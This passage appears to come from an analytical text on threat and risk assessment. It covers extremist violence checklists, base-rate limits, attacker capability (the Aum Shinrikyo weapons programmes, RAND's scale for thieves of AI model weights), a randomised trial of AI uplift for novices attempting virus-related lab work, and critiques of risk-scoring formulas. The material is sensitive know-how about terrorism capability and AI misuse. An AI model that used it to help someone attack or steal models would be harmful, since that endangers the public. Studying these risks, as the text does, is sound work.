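2. Mark each distal characteristic as present, absent or unknown. The ten are a personal grievance joined to moral outrage, an ideology that justifies violence, failure to join an extremist group, dependence on an online community, thwarted career goals, changes in thinking and emotion, failure to form a lasting sexual relationship, mental disorder, unusual creativity, and a history of criminal violence.

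3. Do the same for the warning behaviours:

| Warning behaviour | What the assessor looks for |
|---|---|
| Pathway | Research, planning or preparation for an attack |
| Fixation | A growing preoccupation with a person or cause that damages work and relationships |
| Identification | A wish to be a warrior, or admiration for earlier attackers |
| Novel aggression | A first act of violence, unrelated to the target, that may test his own nerve |
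| Energy burst | A sudden increase in activity connected with the target |
| Leakage | Telling a third party about an intention to do harm |
| Last resort | Signs that he feels he must act now and has no alternative |
| Direct threat | A threat to the target or to the police |

4. Make a judgement. There is no official total. A cluster of distal characteristics alone calls for monitoring, while even one warning behaviour calls for active management, in which police or clinicians try to change the situation.

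5. Repeat the assessment when something changes.

In an invented case, a 29-year-old warehouse worker blames migrants for the loss of his job, spends his evenings on a forum that celebrates violence, and has applied to a far-right group and been rejected. He has at least four distal characteristics and no known warning behaviour, so the assessor recommends monitoring. Two months later he tells a cousin that people will soon remember his name, and the cousin has seen him photographing the entrance to a hostel. The remark is leakage, and the photography may be pathway behaviour. His opinions have not changed, but the case now needs active management. The assessor might arrange an interview, ask about weapons and find out whether the cousin has any influence over him.

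Items marked "unknown" can matter as much as the others. Brugh and colleagues, whose study appears in the 2025 review, tried to score 77 terrorists from public sources and on average could not score half of the items. An assessor who counts "unknown" as "absent" will treat a lack of information as evidence that a person is safe.

Some evidence supports the order of the items, but only among people who attacked. Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues report that Meloy and his co-workers traced the histories of 125 lone attackers and found that most distal characteristics came before the warning behaviours.

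### How well the predictions have turned out

In 1966 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Baxstrom v. Herold* that New York had wrongly kept Johnnie Baxstrom in a secure psychiatric hospital after his prison sentence ended, without the hearing that other patients received. The state then moved 967 patients from its secure hospitals to ordinary ones, though officials had treated them as too dangerous for such places. The sociologists Henry Steadman and Joseph Cocozza followed them for four years. About 20% assaulted someone in that time, and about 3% went back to a secure hospital.

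The result embarrassed people who had defended the confinement, but it was an imperfect test of psychiatrists' judgment because nobody had recorded a forecast for each patient and many patients had reached middle age in custody. It does show that a system can confine hundreds of people as dangerous for years without discovering that most of them are not, since confined patients have little chance to show that they were misjudged.

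Later researchers followed people after formal assessments. Fazel, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour*, combined 73 samples from 13 countries, with 24,847 people, of whom 23.7% offended over an average of about four years. For the tools that predict violence, they counted a rating of moderate or high risk as a prediction that the person would be violent. They reported:

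- sensitivity of 92%: of the people who became violent, the tools had rated 92% as moderate or high risk
- specificity of 36%: of those who did not, the tools had rated 36% as low risk
- a median positive predictive value of 41%: of those rated moderate or high risk, 41% became violent
- a median negative predictive value of 91%: of those rated low risk, 91% did not

In the typical sample, 32% of people became violent. Applying the sensitivity and specificity to 1,000 people with that base rate gives this picture:

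| | Became violent | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or high risk | 294 | 435 | 729 |
| Low risk | 26 | 245 | 271 |

Without a tool, an assessor could give each person a 32% chance of violence. A moderate or high rating raises that only to about 40%, while a low rating reduces it to about 10%. The tools are therefore better at finding people whom a hospital can safely release than people it should keep. Counting only "high risk" as a prediction of violence produces fewer false alarms but misses more of the violent people. Fazel and colleagues found no evidence that actuarial and structured tools differed in accuracy, and concluded that neither should be the sole basis for detention or release.

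The evidence for extremism tools is much weaker. Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues found 20 studies of six instruments, covering 1,106 people. Every study assessed people after the outcome was known, so a researcher who knew that a man had bombed a station could find leakage in a remark that would otherwise have meant nothing.

Four of the studies, covering 238 people, compared TRAP-18 totals with whether each person had committed extremist violence. The average correlation was 0.62, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The figure for the HCR-20, an established tool for psychiatric patients, is about 0.40. Such a large advantage would be surprising for a newer instrument predicting a rarer event, and Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues suspect biased samples or overfitting (fitting the quirks of a small dataset). The four correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.82, and the highest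 came from a study of 44 homeless people with severe mental illness, only two of whom had committed extremist violence. Meloy co-wrote at least eight of the thirteen TRAP-18 studies in the review, although the weakest of the four correlations came from one of his.

None of the 20 studies tested the assessors' final judgements of low, moderate or high risk. This is a serious gap, because assessors' freedom to make that judgement is the main reason to prefer structured tools to a formula.

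Assessors do not always agree with each other. Their agreement is measured with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Two experienced researchers using the ERG22+, a British instrument for assessing extremist offenders, reached 0.93 over 50 cases, but 33 trained practitioners reached only 0.47 and 0.59 on the two cases they rated. *Interrater and intra-rater reliability of the VERA-2R tool* (Duits and Kempes, 2023) reports good to excellent agreement on another instrument, but its raters were also trained researchers, and they had extensive court files on convicted Dutch terrorists.

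The 2025 review covers studies only up to the end of 2021. A separate review by Clesle and colleagues (2024) also found that data on predictive validity were "seldom available".

### Looking for 100 attackers among 10 million people

Even an excellent test would predict an event this rare poorly. Suppose a country has 10 million adults, 100 of whom will attack someone, and a test has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, far better than the violence tools in the 2012 study.

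- It flags 90 of the 100 attackers and misses 10.
- It also flags 1% of the other 9,999,900 people, which is 99,999.
- Of the 100,089 people it flags, 90 are attackers, or about 1 in 1,100.

By Bayes' rule, being flagged by the test raises a person's estimated probability of attacking from 1 in 100,000 to about 90 in 100,000. Investigating everyone on the list for a week each would take more than 2,000 investigators a year. For half of the flagged people to be attackers, the test's specificity would have to be about 99.999%. With the 92% sensitivity and 36% specificity of the real violence tools, the list would contain 6.4 million people.

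The same imaginary test would do well in a group where attacks were common. Among 1,000 people, 50 of whom would attack, it would flag 45 attackers and about 10 others. So a tool that works in a prison may be useless for screening the public. *Violent risk assessment* reports that assessors often fail to take base rates into account. Assessors using extremism tools would have little data for doing so, because Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues found no direct evidence of how many false alarms these tools produce in use.

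A second, independent test with the same accuracy would cut the list to 81 attackers and 1,000 other people, so about 1 in 13 people on it would be an attacker. In practice, both tests would probably flag an angry man who has violent opinions but no intention of hurting anyone.

### Using the tools for support and attention

Defenders of these tools reply that nobody should use them to sort the population into attackers and others. Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues think professionals can use them as checklists, to remember what to ask and to identify where help may be needed. A false alarm is less serious if it leads to a conversation about housing than if it leads to imprisonment.

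The reply is strongest when threat assessment begins with a report from someone who is worried. Suppose that 1,000 such reports a year include 10 future attackers. A test that flags 90% of attackers and clears 99% of other people would then flag 9 attackers and about 10 others, without screening the millions of people nobody reported. This approach depends on people coming forward, and Fein and Vossekuil note that some attackers never come to the authorities' attention beforehand.

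This argument is weaker as a defence of screening, because choosing whom to visit is still a classification, only with milder consequences. Suppose officials offer support to all 100,089 people on the long list, and the offer prevents one attack in ten. It would prevent 9 attacks, or about one for every 11,000 visits. That might be worth the money if the visits were harmless. But if one visit in 1,000 led somebody to lose a job or a marriage, about 100 people would suffer that loss, and nearly all of them would never have attacked anyone.

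Legislators do not always accept that risk assessment tools are only for guidance. Skeem's *Current Directions in Violence Risk Assessment* describes a Virginia law on sexually violent predators that names an instrument and the score a person must reach before the commitment process can continue. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Review of violent extremism risk assessment tools in Division 104 control orders* examined the TRAP-18, the ERG22+ and other tools for use in cases where a court may restrict someone's liberty, including after a sentence ends.

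Risk tools may not lead to better support. Viljoen, Cochrane and Jonnson reviewed what professionals did after using them and found that many of the needs identified went unaddressed. They also found mixed and insufficient evidence that the tools reduce violence, though the tools seemed to help more where agencies introduced them carefully and trained staff in what to do with the results. According to *Dealing With Radicalised Youth Offenders*, a youth justice unit in New South Wales tried the TRAP-18 and found it of limited use for managing young people in custody because it was designed for investigations.

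## Judging what an actor can do

A man who wants to kill thousands of people, and is willing to go to prison for it, may have no way of doing it. Whether he is able to depends on the act he has in mind, the target and how much time he has. An assessor who calls someone "highly capable" should therefore say what that person could do, against what target, and by when.

### The inputs to capability

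An assessor can break capability into eight inputs:

| Input | What the assessor asks |
|---|---|
| Money | How much could the actor spend on this project, after paying for everything else it does? |
| Skilled people | How many people have the right training, and would it trust them with the plan? |
| Knowledge | Does it know what to do, including the things people learn only by practice? |
| Materials | Can it get the equipment and supplies? |
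| Access | Can it reach the target, or does it have someone inside? |
| Organisation | Can it keep a project going when people quarrel, leave or fail? |
| Secrecy | Can it do all this without the police noticing? |
| Time | How long can it continue before it runs out of patience or gets caught? |

It's tempting to add these up, but a large surplus of one input may do nothing for a shortage of another. Suppose a project takes $1 million, ten specialists and 12 months, and a group has $20 million, one specialist and 24 months. If nothing can replace the specialists, the group's capability for this project is the smallest of the three ratios between what it has and what it needs:

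capability = min(20/1, 1/10, 24/12) = min(20, 0.1, 2) = 0.1

So the group can do about a tenth of the work. Another $20 million wouldn't change that, but a second specialist would double it to a fifth. An assessor who averaged the three ratios would get about 7.4 and think the group had several times what it needed.

An actor can often make up for a shortage of one input with another. It can use money to buy equipment and hire people, and an amateur with enough time can learn. But a group that advertises for specialists loses some secrecy, and a recruit with the right degree may never have done the practical work. The assessor needs to find the shortage that the actor can't fix with money.

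### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult whose 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people, had plenty of most things an attack requires. According to CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal published at West Point, its followers had given it hundreds of millions of dollars, and it recruited scientists from among Japan's brightest people. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, wanted to hasten the end of the world.

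The cult also tried to make biological weapons, and that programme seems to have harmed nobody. Danzig, Sageman and Leighton (2011), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, investigated why. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, led the study, and his team interviewed leading members of the cult, some of them on death row. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, sets out what they learned. (He had worked on the early stages of the project himself.)

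The head of the biological programme had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had done doctoral studies in virology. But he wasn't a microbiologist, and he lacked tacit knowledge of bacteria, the skill people gain through practice and can't fully write down. Danzig thought such knowledge mattered more in biology than in chemistry. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that, at the launch of his study, he said biology takes "a hands-on feel", whereas someone with the right training in chemistry can follow a recipe.

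The cult also had few people it could use. It had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, but only about a dozen, all from Asahara's inner circle, personally carried out its crimes. Others worked in its weapons facilities, often without knowing what they were making. The cult lacked good materials because it avoided legitimate suppliers, fearing that the police could trace a purchase. It was also badly organised. When the police arrested three leaders over a land fraud in 1990, the cult assumed a raid was coming and dismantled its facilities. It released one product even though tests on mice had shown no effect.

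Bleek thinks the biological programme would have failed several times over. The cult probably never obtained a dangerous organism, but if it had, it would have struggled to produce it, to avoid infecting its own members, and to deliver it. When a project has to pass several stages, its chance of success is a product:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is the chance of passing one stage, given that the actor has passed the earlier ones. In a made-up example with four stages at 10% each, the chance of success is 1 in 10,000. If someone gave the actor a perfect solution to the first stage, its chance of success would rise tenfold, but only to 1 in 1,000.

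This is a single, very strange case. Bleek blames the cult's bungling about as much as the difficulty of the task, so a more careful group with the same money might get further. An assessor who saw the biological attacks fail in 1993 might also have dismissed the cult as a threat, but it kept trying, turned to chemical weapons, and killed people with them. Asahara concluded from the failures that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

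### Two scales for rating capability

Assessors who compare many actors usually want a scale. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, developed one while studying how to protect the "weights" of advanced AI models. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's restrictions. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, use the same scale for thefts of the know-how behind the models. It has five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5:

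| Category | People | Time | Budget (up to) | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure or, for an insider, access |
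| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and the help of a state |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of published work | Several years | $1 billion | State infrastructure built up over decades |

The categories are grades of operations, so one actor can appear in several. The leading cyber powers can each run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, but they reserve OC5 for a handful of top priorities. The category a company faces therefore depends partly on how much a government wants what the company has.

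Intent also affects RAND's ratings of what each category of attacker can do. Its experts scored the feasibility of 38 attack methods from 1 to 5, based on both whether an attacker could carry out the attack and whether it would be willing to, given the costs and risks. Multiplying these scores by a separate score for intent would count intent twice.

The experts agreed less about OC4 and OC5, the most capable attackers and the ones who could do the most harm, than about OC1 to OC3. Many of RAND's interviewees from national security thought that most advanced state attacks never become public, so a count of known attacks would underestimate states. RAND also warns against judging a state by the cost of a single attack. If a state spends $10 million developing a method and uses it 100 times, each use costs $100,000, plus a little for the operation itself. An outsider who priced one attack at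 $10 million might conclude that few targets were worth attacking.

The other scale comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* rates an adversary's capability from very low to very high, by its expertise, resources and opportunities:

| Level | Score out of 100 | Expertise and resources |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 96–100 | Very sophisticated expertise, well resourced |
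| High | 80–95 | Sophisticated expertise, significant resources |
| Moderate | 21–79 | Moderate |
| Low | 5–20 | Limited |
| Very low | 0–4 | Very limited |

NIST gives no budgets or staff numbers, so two assessors could put the same gang at different levels without either making a mistake. It rates intent and targeting on separate tables, which makes double counting less likely. It also encourages organisations to adapt the scales to their circumstances.

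Consider a senior researcher at an AI company who has a grudge, $5,000 in savings, no experience of hacking, and permission to read the weights. On RAND's scale he is OC3, in the same category as a gang of ten professionals with $1 million. On NIST's scale his expertise and resources are limited at best, which suggests a score of 5 to 20, while the gang might get 80 to 95. His opportunities are excellent, but NIST's levels assume that expertise, resources and opportunities rise together, and none of them describes a man who is poor, unskilled and already inside. (The guide does list "privileged insider" as a type of adversary, in a different table.)

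RAND groups the researcher with the gang because a company has to invest about as much to stop either. OC3 is the better rating of his ability to steal the weights, since he already has the input that outsiders find hardest to get. But it would be a bad guide to anything else he might try. He is no more capable of breaking into a rival company than any other amateur, and neither rating covers what he could do with the weights after stealing them.

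A rich cult without a single competent hacker would be hard to place on either scale. It might rate OC5 by budget but OC1 by staff. RAND acknowledges that it combined funding, expertise, staff and access into one dimension to allow a rough comparison. For the cult, the staff rating is the better guide, at least until it hires a competent hacker.

### Why capability can change overnight

An actor's capability can change faster than its aims, and sometimes the actor does nothing to bring the change about.

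A sponsor with $1 million could enable a lone OC2 hacker to hire an OC3 team within months. This works only if the actor was mainly short of money. Another $1 million would have done little for Aum Shinrikyo's biologists, because money wasn't what limited them.

Stealing a trained model lets an actor skip the most expensive part of the work, which is training it. RAND cites reports that training GPT-4, a leading AI model of 2023, used about $78 million of computing, and estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent for about 750 words. A thief pays only the running costs. So does anyone who downloads a leaked model, and nobody can recall the files once they are out. By RAND's count, this had already happened to one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably to two.

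Know-how leaks even more easily than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that an employee can give away a valuable technique in a conversation, in a conference talk, or by leaving it on a screen visible to others. The specialists they asked judged some methods of theft feasible even for OC1, such as learning from former employees who talk or using exposed passwords. These methods work because the defender has been careless, so an actor's capability against a company can also rise when the company's security gets worse.

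An actor can also become more capable because its tools get cheaper. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" (Ho et al., 2024) reports that, for language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, and at constant prices for computing, a task that needs $1 million of computing today would need about $350,000 in a year and $44,000 in three years. A group with $50,000 could then afford it without raising more money.

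Even a small chance of getting a powerful tool can account for most of the danger. Suppose a group has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster this year with its own resources, and a 1 in 100 chance with a certain stolen model. If there is a 5% chance that it gets the model at the start of the year, its overall chance is:

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.000595

That is about 6 in 10,000, and 84% of it comes from the unlikely case in which the group gets the model. An assessor who rated the group only on what it had in January would underestimate the danger by a factor of six.

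### Measuring uplift

Uplift is how much more an actor can do with a tool than without it. Researchers usually measure it by giving the tool to some people and not to others, setting both groups the same task, and comparing how many succeed. If a proportion p₁ succeed with the tool and p₀ succeed without it, a researcher can report the ratio p₁/p₀ or the difference p₁ − p₀. A tool that raises success from 1% to 2% has the same ratio as one that raises it from 40% to 80%, but among 100 people who try, the first tool produces one more success and the second produces 40.

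The result also depends on what people without the tool are assumed to use instead. They could still use a library or a search engine, so comparing the tool with nothing would overstate how much it helps. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has defined one of its danger thresholds by how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. Someone who compared the same model with last year's chatbots would find less uplift, even if the model were just as dangerous.

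Most evidence about AI and biology comes from written tests. Models do very well on these, often better than experts, but the tests can't show whether a beginner with a chatbot could do the work in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that examined this question.

Researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. They randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with the developers' safety filters switched off, and gave the other 76 access to the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked by themselves in an equipped laboratory on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Their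 only training was in safety and, for four hours, in how to use AI. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are about equally consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters and with AI multiplying it by two and a half.

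The interval is wide because very few participants finished. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting about 19% to finish without AI and 40% with it, and a panel of specialists and expert forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The trial found no statistically significant uplift. But with so few finishing, it had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, so it would probably have missed a moderate uplift.

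Other measures suggest a small benefit from AI. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. Its largest lead was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. When they pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They used the pooled model because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they chose in advance.

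Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show beginners what to do with their hands. On one of the harder tasks, the models often recommended the wrong materials. Over the weeks, participants who used AI came to think less of it, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped.

Some of this evidence supports Danzig's view that biology takes practice, since about 94% of the people in both groups failed to complete the core tasks. But specialists had expected growing cells to be hard because it takes practice, and more than half of the beginners managed it without AI or a teacher. An assessor shouldn't assume that every skill experts learn at the bench is too hard for a novice.

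### What the evidence can show about newer models

The trial is good evidence about novices using the AI models of mid-2025, and it probably rules out very large uplift for them on similar tasks. It can't set an upper limit on the uplift from newer models, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate even for mid-2025. A better model may correct the wrong recommendations, though it would not necessarily replace the videos. The participants also received a laboratory and supplies and never had to hide their work, so the trial tested only some of what a real attacker would need.

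AI companies also publish judgements about their own latest models, including how much these might help a group that already has money and trained scientists. A company can test a model before anyone else sees it, so its judgement is more current than any trial. But the company chooses the tests and often keeps the details private. It also has reasons to distort its judgement either way, since a reassuring one makes the model easier to release and an alarming one advertises the model's power. Unless the tests include people doing the physical work, the company is still inferring from the model's good answers that it would help people get real results.

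A company could report large uplift for well-resourced groups, and a trial could find little for novices, without either being wrong. Suppose a project has three stages (planning, practical work and delivery), and a model helps only with planning. These chances of passing each stage are invented:

| | Planning, without AI | Planning, with AI | Practical work | Delivery | Overall, without AI | Overall, with AI |
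|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 10% | 50% | 5% | 5% | 0.025% | 0.125% |
| Trained team | 20% | 60% | 80% | 80% | 12.8% | 38.4% |

The model multiplies the novice's chance by five, but this adds only a tenth of a percentage point, a gain too small for a trial of 153 people to detect. It multiplies the team's chance by only three, which adds nearly 26 points. It would take 256 such novices to add as many expected disasters as the one team, so evidence about novices can't replace evidence about trained teams.

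A trial with trained scientists and current models would fill part of the gap, but it would be slow. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, and AI companies released stronger models in between. Anyone judging a model in the month of its release will have to rely on written tests, the developer's own account, and trials of its predecessors.

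## Combining the factors into a score

After judging what several actors want, whether they would act and what they can do, an assessor still has to decide which to worry about most. The simplest procedure is to rate each factor on a scale, multiply the ratings, and rank the actors by the result. This takes minutes, anyone can check the arithmetic, and officials can read the ranking without knowing statistics. Singer's formula multiplied two factors, while the usual formula in security work multiplies three.

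### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

*Definition of Risk*, part of a training course from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), describes this formula as widely used, and it still is. In *New risk assessment model* (2026), David Riedman, who writes a newsletter on risk and security, calls it standard across the security and emergency management industry, though he thinks there is a better way.

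If all three terms are real quantities, their product is the expected harm. Suppose there is a 2% chance that someone attacks a stadium this year, an attack would have a 50% chance of success, and a successful attack would kill 300 people on average. The expected harm is 0.02 × 0.5 × 300 = 3 deaths. But assessors seldom have such numbers, so they often use ratings from 1 to 4 or 1 to 5 instead, and the meaning of the product of three ratings is much less clear.

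### The Joint Risk Analysis Methodology

The US Defense Department has a general method called the Joint Risk Analysis Methodology, or JRAM, which the Joint Staff first published in 2016. An assessor names a harmful event, then judges its probability and its consequence. One component of the department applies it to terrorism like this:

1. Experienced staff answer a survey about the threat and another about American operations against it.
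2. The assessor subtracts the operations result from the threat result and assigns a category from 1 to 4. In category 1, the pressure from operations exceeds the threat. In category 2, operations can contain the threat, and in category 3 they can't. In category 4, the threat overwhelms them or nobody is checking it. The category number serves as the probability.
3. The assessor rates the consequence from 1 to 4, using past events as a guide.
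4. Multiplying the two numbers gives a score from 1 to 16, which corresponds to a low, moderate, significant or high risk.
5. The assessor plots the result on a chart, partly by judgement.

These are the guides for step 3:

| Consequence | Example |
|---|---|
| 1, minor | The bombing of the destroyer USS Cole in 2000 |
| 2, modest | The American withdrawal from Lebanon after the 1983 bombing of the Marine barracks |
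| 3, major | The attacks of September 11, 2001 |
| 4, extreme | An existential threat, such as a large-scale attack with weapons of mass destruction |

A group that operations can't contain, and that might carry out something like September 11, would score 3 × 3 = 9.

The category in step 2 measures the balance between a threat and the effort against it, which is useful but isn't the probability of an attack in any stated period. A bigger problem is that the consequence scale rates the Cole bombing 1 and September 11 only 3, although the Cole bombing killed 17 sailors and September 11 killed almost 3,000 people, about 175 times as many.

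Multiplying the ratings can give two very different dangers the same score. An unchecked group that might bomb a ship scores 4 × 1 = 4, and a well-contained group that might use a weapon of mass destruction scores 1 × 4 = 4. Suppose the unchecked group has an 80% chance of killing 17 people this year, and the contained group has a 1% chance of killing 100,000. The expected deaths are about 14 for the unchecked group and 1,000 for the contained one.

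In the December 2023 edition of the manual, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2023) pointed out that a "very likely" event with minor consequences and a "very unlikely" one with extreme consequences are both rated moderate, and they told assessors to report the likelihood and consequence levels along with the rating. They also advised readers to treat a result on the chart as a small ellipse, not a precise point.

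The example scale deliberately had no level below "very unlikely", because reducing the likelihood from there to zero may take an enormous amount of money and effort. That may be sensible for a commander planning a campaign, but it is a poor way to rate catastrophes, because events with a 1 in 100 chance and a 1 in a million chance get the same rating.

### Two actors on two scales

An assessor can score actors in the same way, using the preferences, willingness and resources of the 2023 profile. Imagine that actor A is a doomsday sect with almost no money, and actor B is a rich organisation with a much less extreme aim and some readiness to break the law. The assessor rates each factor from 1 to 5:

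| | Preferences | Willingness | Resources | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor A | 5 | 5 | 1 | 25 |
| Actor B | 2 | 3 | 5 | 30 |

B ranks first. But nobody has said how much more dangerous a 5 is than a 4. Suppose each step on the scale stands for a doubling, so that the labels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 stand for 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16:

| | Preferences | Willingness | Resources | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
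| Actor A | 16 | 16 | 1 | 256 |
| Actor B | 2 | 4 | 16 | 128 |

Now A ranks first by a factor of two, even though the assessor has learned nothing new about either actor and every label is the same.

This happens because the labels are ordinal, which means they rank the levels but don't measure the distance between them. A product depends on ratios, and the first table treats a 5 as five times a 1 only because somebody chose those numerals for the form. The letters A to E would give the same order, and nobody would multiply them. Slides on rating risks to weapon systems from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE, 2022) list this problem among the faults of the usual five-point method, along with inconsistent scoring, even with strict categories, and a lack of research evidence that the method works.

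An assessor who adds the ratings instead is still deciding what the steps are worth, because adding the ratings always gives the same ranking as multiplying on the doubling scale. With adding, A gets 11 and B gets 10.

Doubling may be wrong too. RAND's five categories of attacker have budgets that rise from $1,000 to $1 billion, with each step multiplying the money by ten or a hundred. If the resources rating stood for those budgets, and the other two ratings still doubled, B would score more than 30,000 times as high as A. This would be absurd as a measure of danger, since a million times the money doesn't make an actor a million times as likely to succeed. But it shows that the same ratings can produce very different scores, depending on what each step stands for.

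Some rankings stay the same however much each step on the scales is worth. An actor rated 4, 4, 5 will always rank above B, because it is higher on preferences and willingness and equal on resources. But if one actor is higher on one factor and lower on another, either can rank first, depending on the scales. If all combinations of three five-point ratings are equally common, the order depends on the scales for about 58% of pairs.

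Ratings that start at 1 can never multiply to zero, unlike the factors in Singer's formula. A perfectly peaceful government with the world's largest army would still score 1 × 1 × 5 = 5.

### Cox's objections

The best-developed critique of the three-factor formula is *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2008). Cox began with a framework that the Department of Homeland Security used for protecting important sites, then turned to problems with the formula itself. Several of these problems remain even if the assessor uses real probabilities.

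The most serious objection is that the formula leaves out correlations among its terms. An attacker who has found a weak point is both more likely to attack and more likely to succeed, so threat and vulnerability often rise together. An analyst who multiplies their estimated averages will therefore underestimate the danger.

Here is an invented case. Groups X and Y would each kill 1,000 people if they succeeded. Analysts think it 50% likely that X has recruited an insider at its target:

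| | Chance it attacks | Chance an attack succeeds | Chance of a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, with an insider | 40% | 80% | 32% |
| X, without one | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Y | 30% | 50% | 15% |

X's true chance of a successful attack is halfway between 32% and 2%, which is 17%, so X's expected deaths are 0.17 × 1,000 = 170. The formula instead multiplies X's average chance of an attack, 25%, by its average chance of success, 50%, which gives 0.25 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 125 expected deaths. Because the formula gives Y 150, it wrongly ranks Y as more dangerous than X.

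The formula works if the analyst uses the right number for vulnerability, which is X's chance of success in the circumstances in which it would attack. X attacks mostly when it has an insider, so that chance is 68%, and the formula gives 0.25 × 0.68 × 1,000 = 170. But this chance is hard to estimate. An engineer who inspects a fence can estimate how often a random intruder would get over it, but to estimate how often this group would succeed on the day it chose, he would need to know how it chooses.

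Cox and Gerald Brown of the Naval Postgraduate School made this point in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011). In their example, the chance of success varies from day to day, and the attacker acts only when it reaches some minimum. If the chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100% on a given day, an attacker who waits for at least 80% will succeed 90% of the time, and one who waits for at least 40% will succeed 70% of the time. An inspector who averages over all days will report 50%, which is too low for both. The first attacker waits about five days on average and the second less than two, so patience changes the threat as well as the vulnerability.

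Negative correlation can make a coarse rating even worse. A risk matrix is a grid with probability along one side and harm along the other. The blog Eight to Late (2009) explains Cox's result that if more likely events tend to do less harm, ranking risks at random can be better than using the matrix.

A grid that combines two factors can rank risks less accurately than chance. Suppose a two-by-two grid counts a probability above 50% and a loss above $50 million as high, and rates a risk as medium if one of the two is high and as low if neither is. A 65% chance of losing $10 million is then a medium risk and a 40% chance of losing $35 million is a low one, although the expected losses are $6.5 million and $14 million. The grid gets the order wrong for every pair of a medium and a low risk in which each risk's percentage and number of millions add up to 75, whereas random ordering would get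 about half of those pairs right. In these pairs, the risk with the higher probability has the smaller loss, and actors may show a similar pattern, since people who want to end the world seldom have the means to do it.

Cox also objected that the risks can't simply be added. Actors A and B score 25 and 30, for a total of 55. But if B funds A, the sect will have the extreme aim, the willingness and the money, and will score 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. Separate scores for a fanatic and a potential backer leave out the danger that the backer will fund the fanatic.

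His objection about budgets matters most to an official who has to spend money. A ranking by size of risk leaves out how much of each risk the money would remove. Imagine an official with $10 million and three risks:

| Risk | Expected deaths | Cost of the remedy | Deaths it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | $10 million | 10 |
| Q | 40 | $5 million | 20 |
| R | 40 | $5 million | 20 |

She prevents 10 deaths if she starts at the top of the list and spends everything on P, but 40 if she chooses by deaths prevented per dollar and pays for the remedies for Q and R.

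In *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets*, Cox (2012) measured this loss in simulations. He chose conditions that were easy for the simple formulas, with independent factors, evenly spread values, and remedies that did not affect one another. For a given cost, the formulas sometimes achieved only 60% of the largest possible risk reduction. Ranking by risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98 to 100%, except when the budget could address only a few risks.

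To use the better index, assessors would have to estimate how much each remedy reduces the risk, which is hard because real remedies interact. Cox (2009) commented on a system that ranked protective measures at Navy facilities by risk reduction, and warned that such scores can also mislead if they leave out connections between threats, shared uncertainties and the attacker's response.

Finally, he thought the three numbers were subjective and ambiguous. If one analyst rates the threat to a dam as the chance that anyone attacks it this year, and another rates it as the chance that a known group does, their ratings will differ even if they agree about the facts. A careful definition can remove that ambiguity. Accounting for the correlations is harder, because it requires knowledge about the attacker that the analyst may not have.

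### The defence by Ezell and colleagues

Barry Ezell and four colleagues defended the formula in a 2010 article on probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism. They called expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk" (quoted by Brown and Cox). In their view, every probability depends on what we currently know, for terrorists as much as for floods or failing machinery. An analyst who doesn't know everything can still give a probability, and decision-makers need something to start from.

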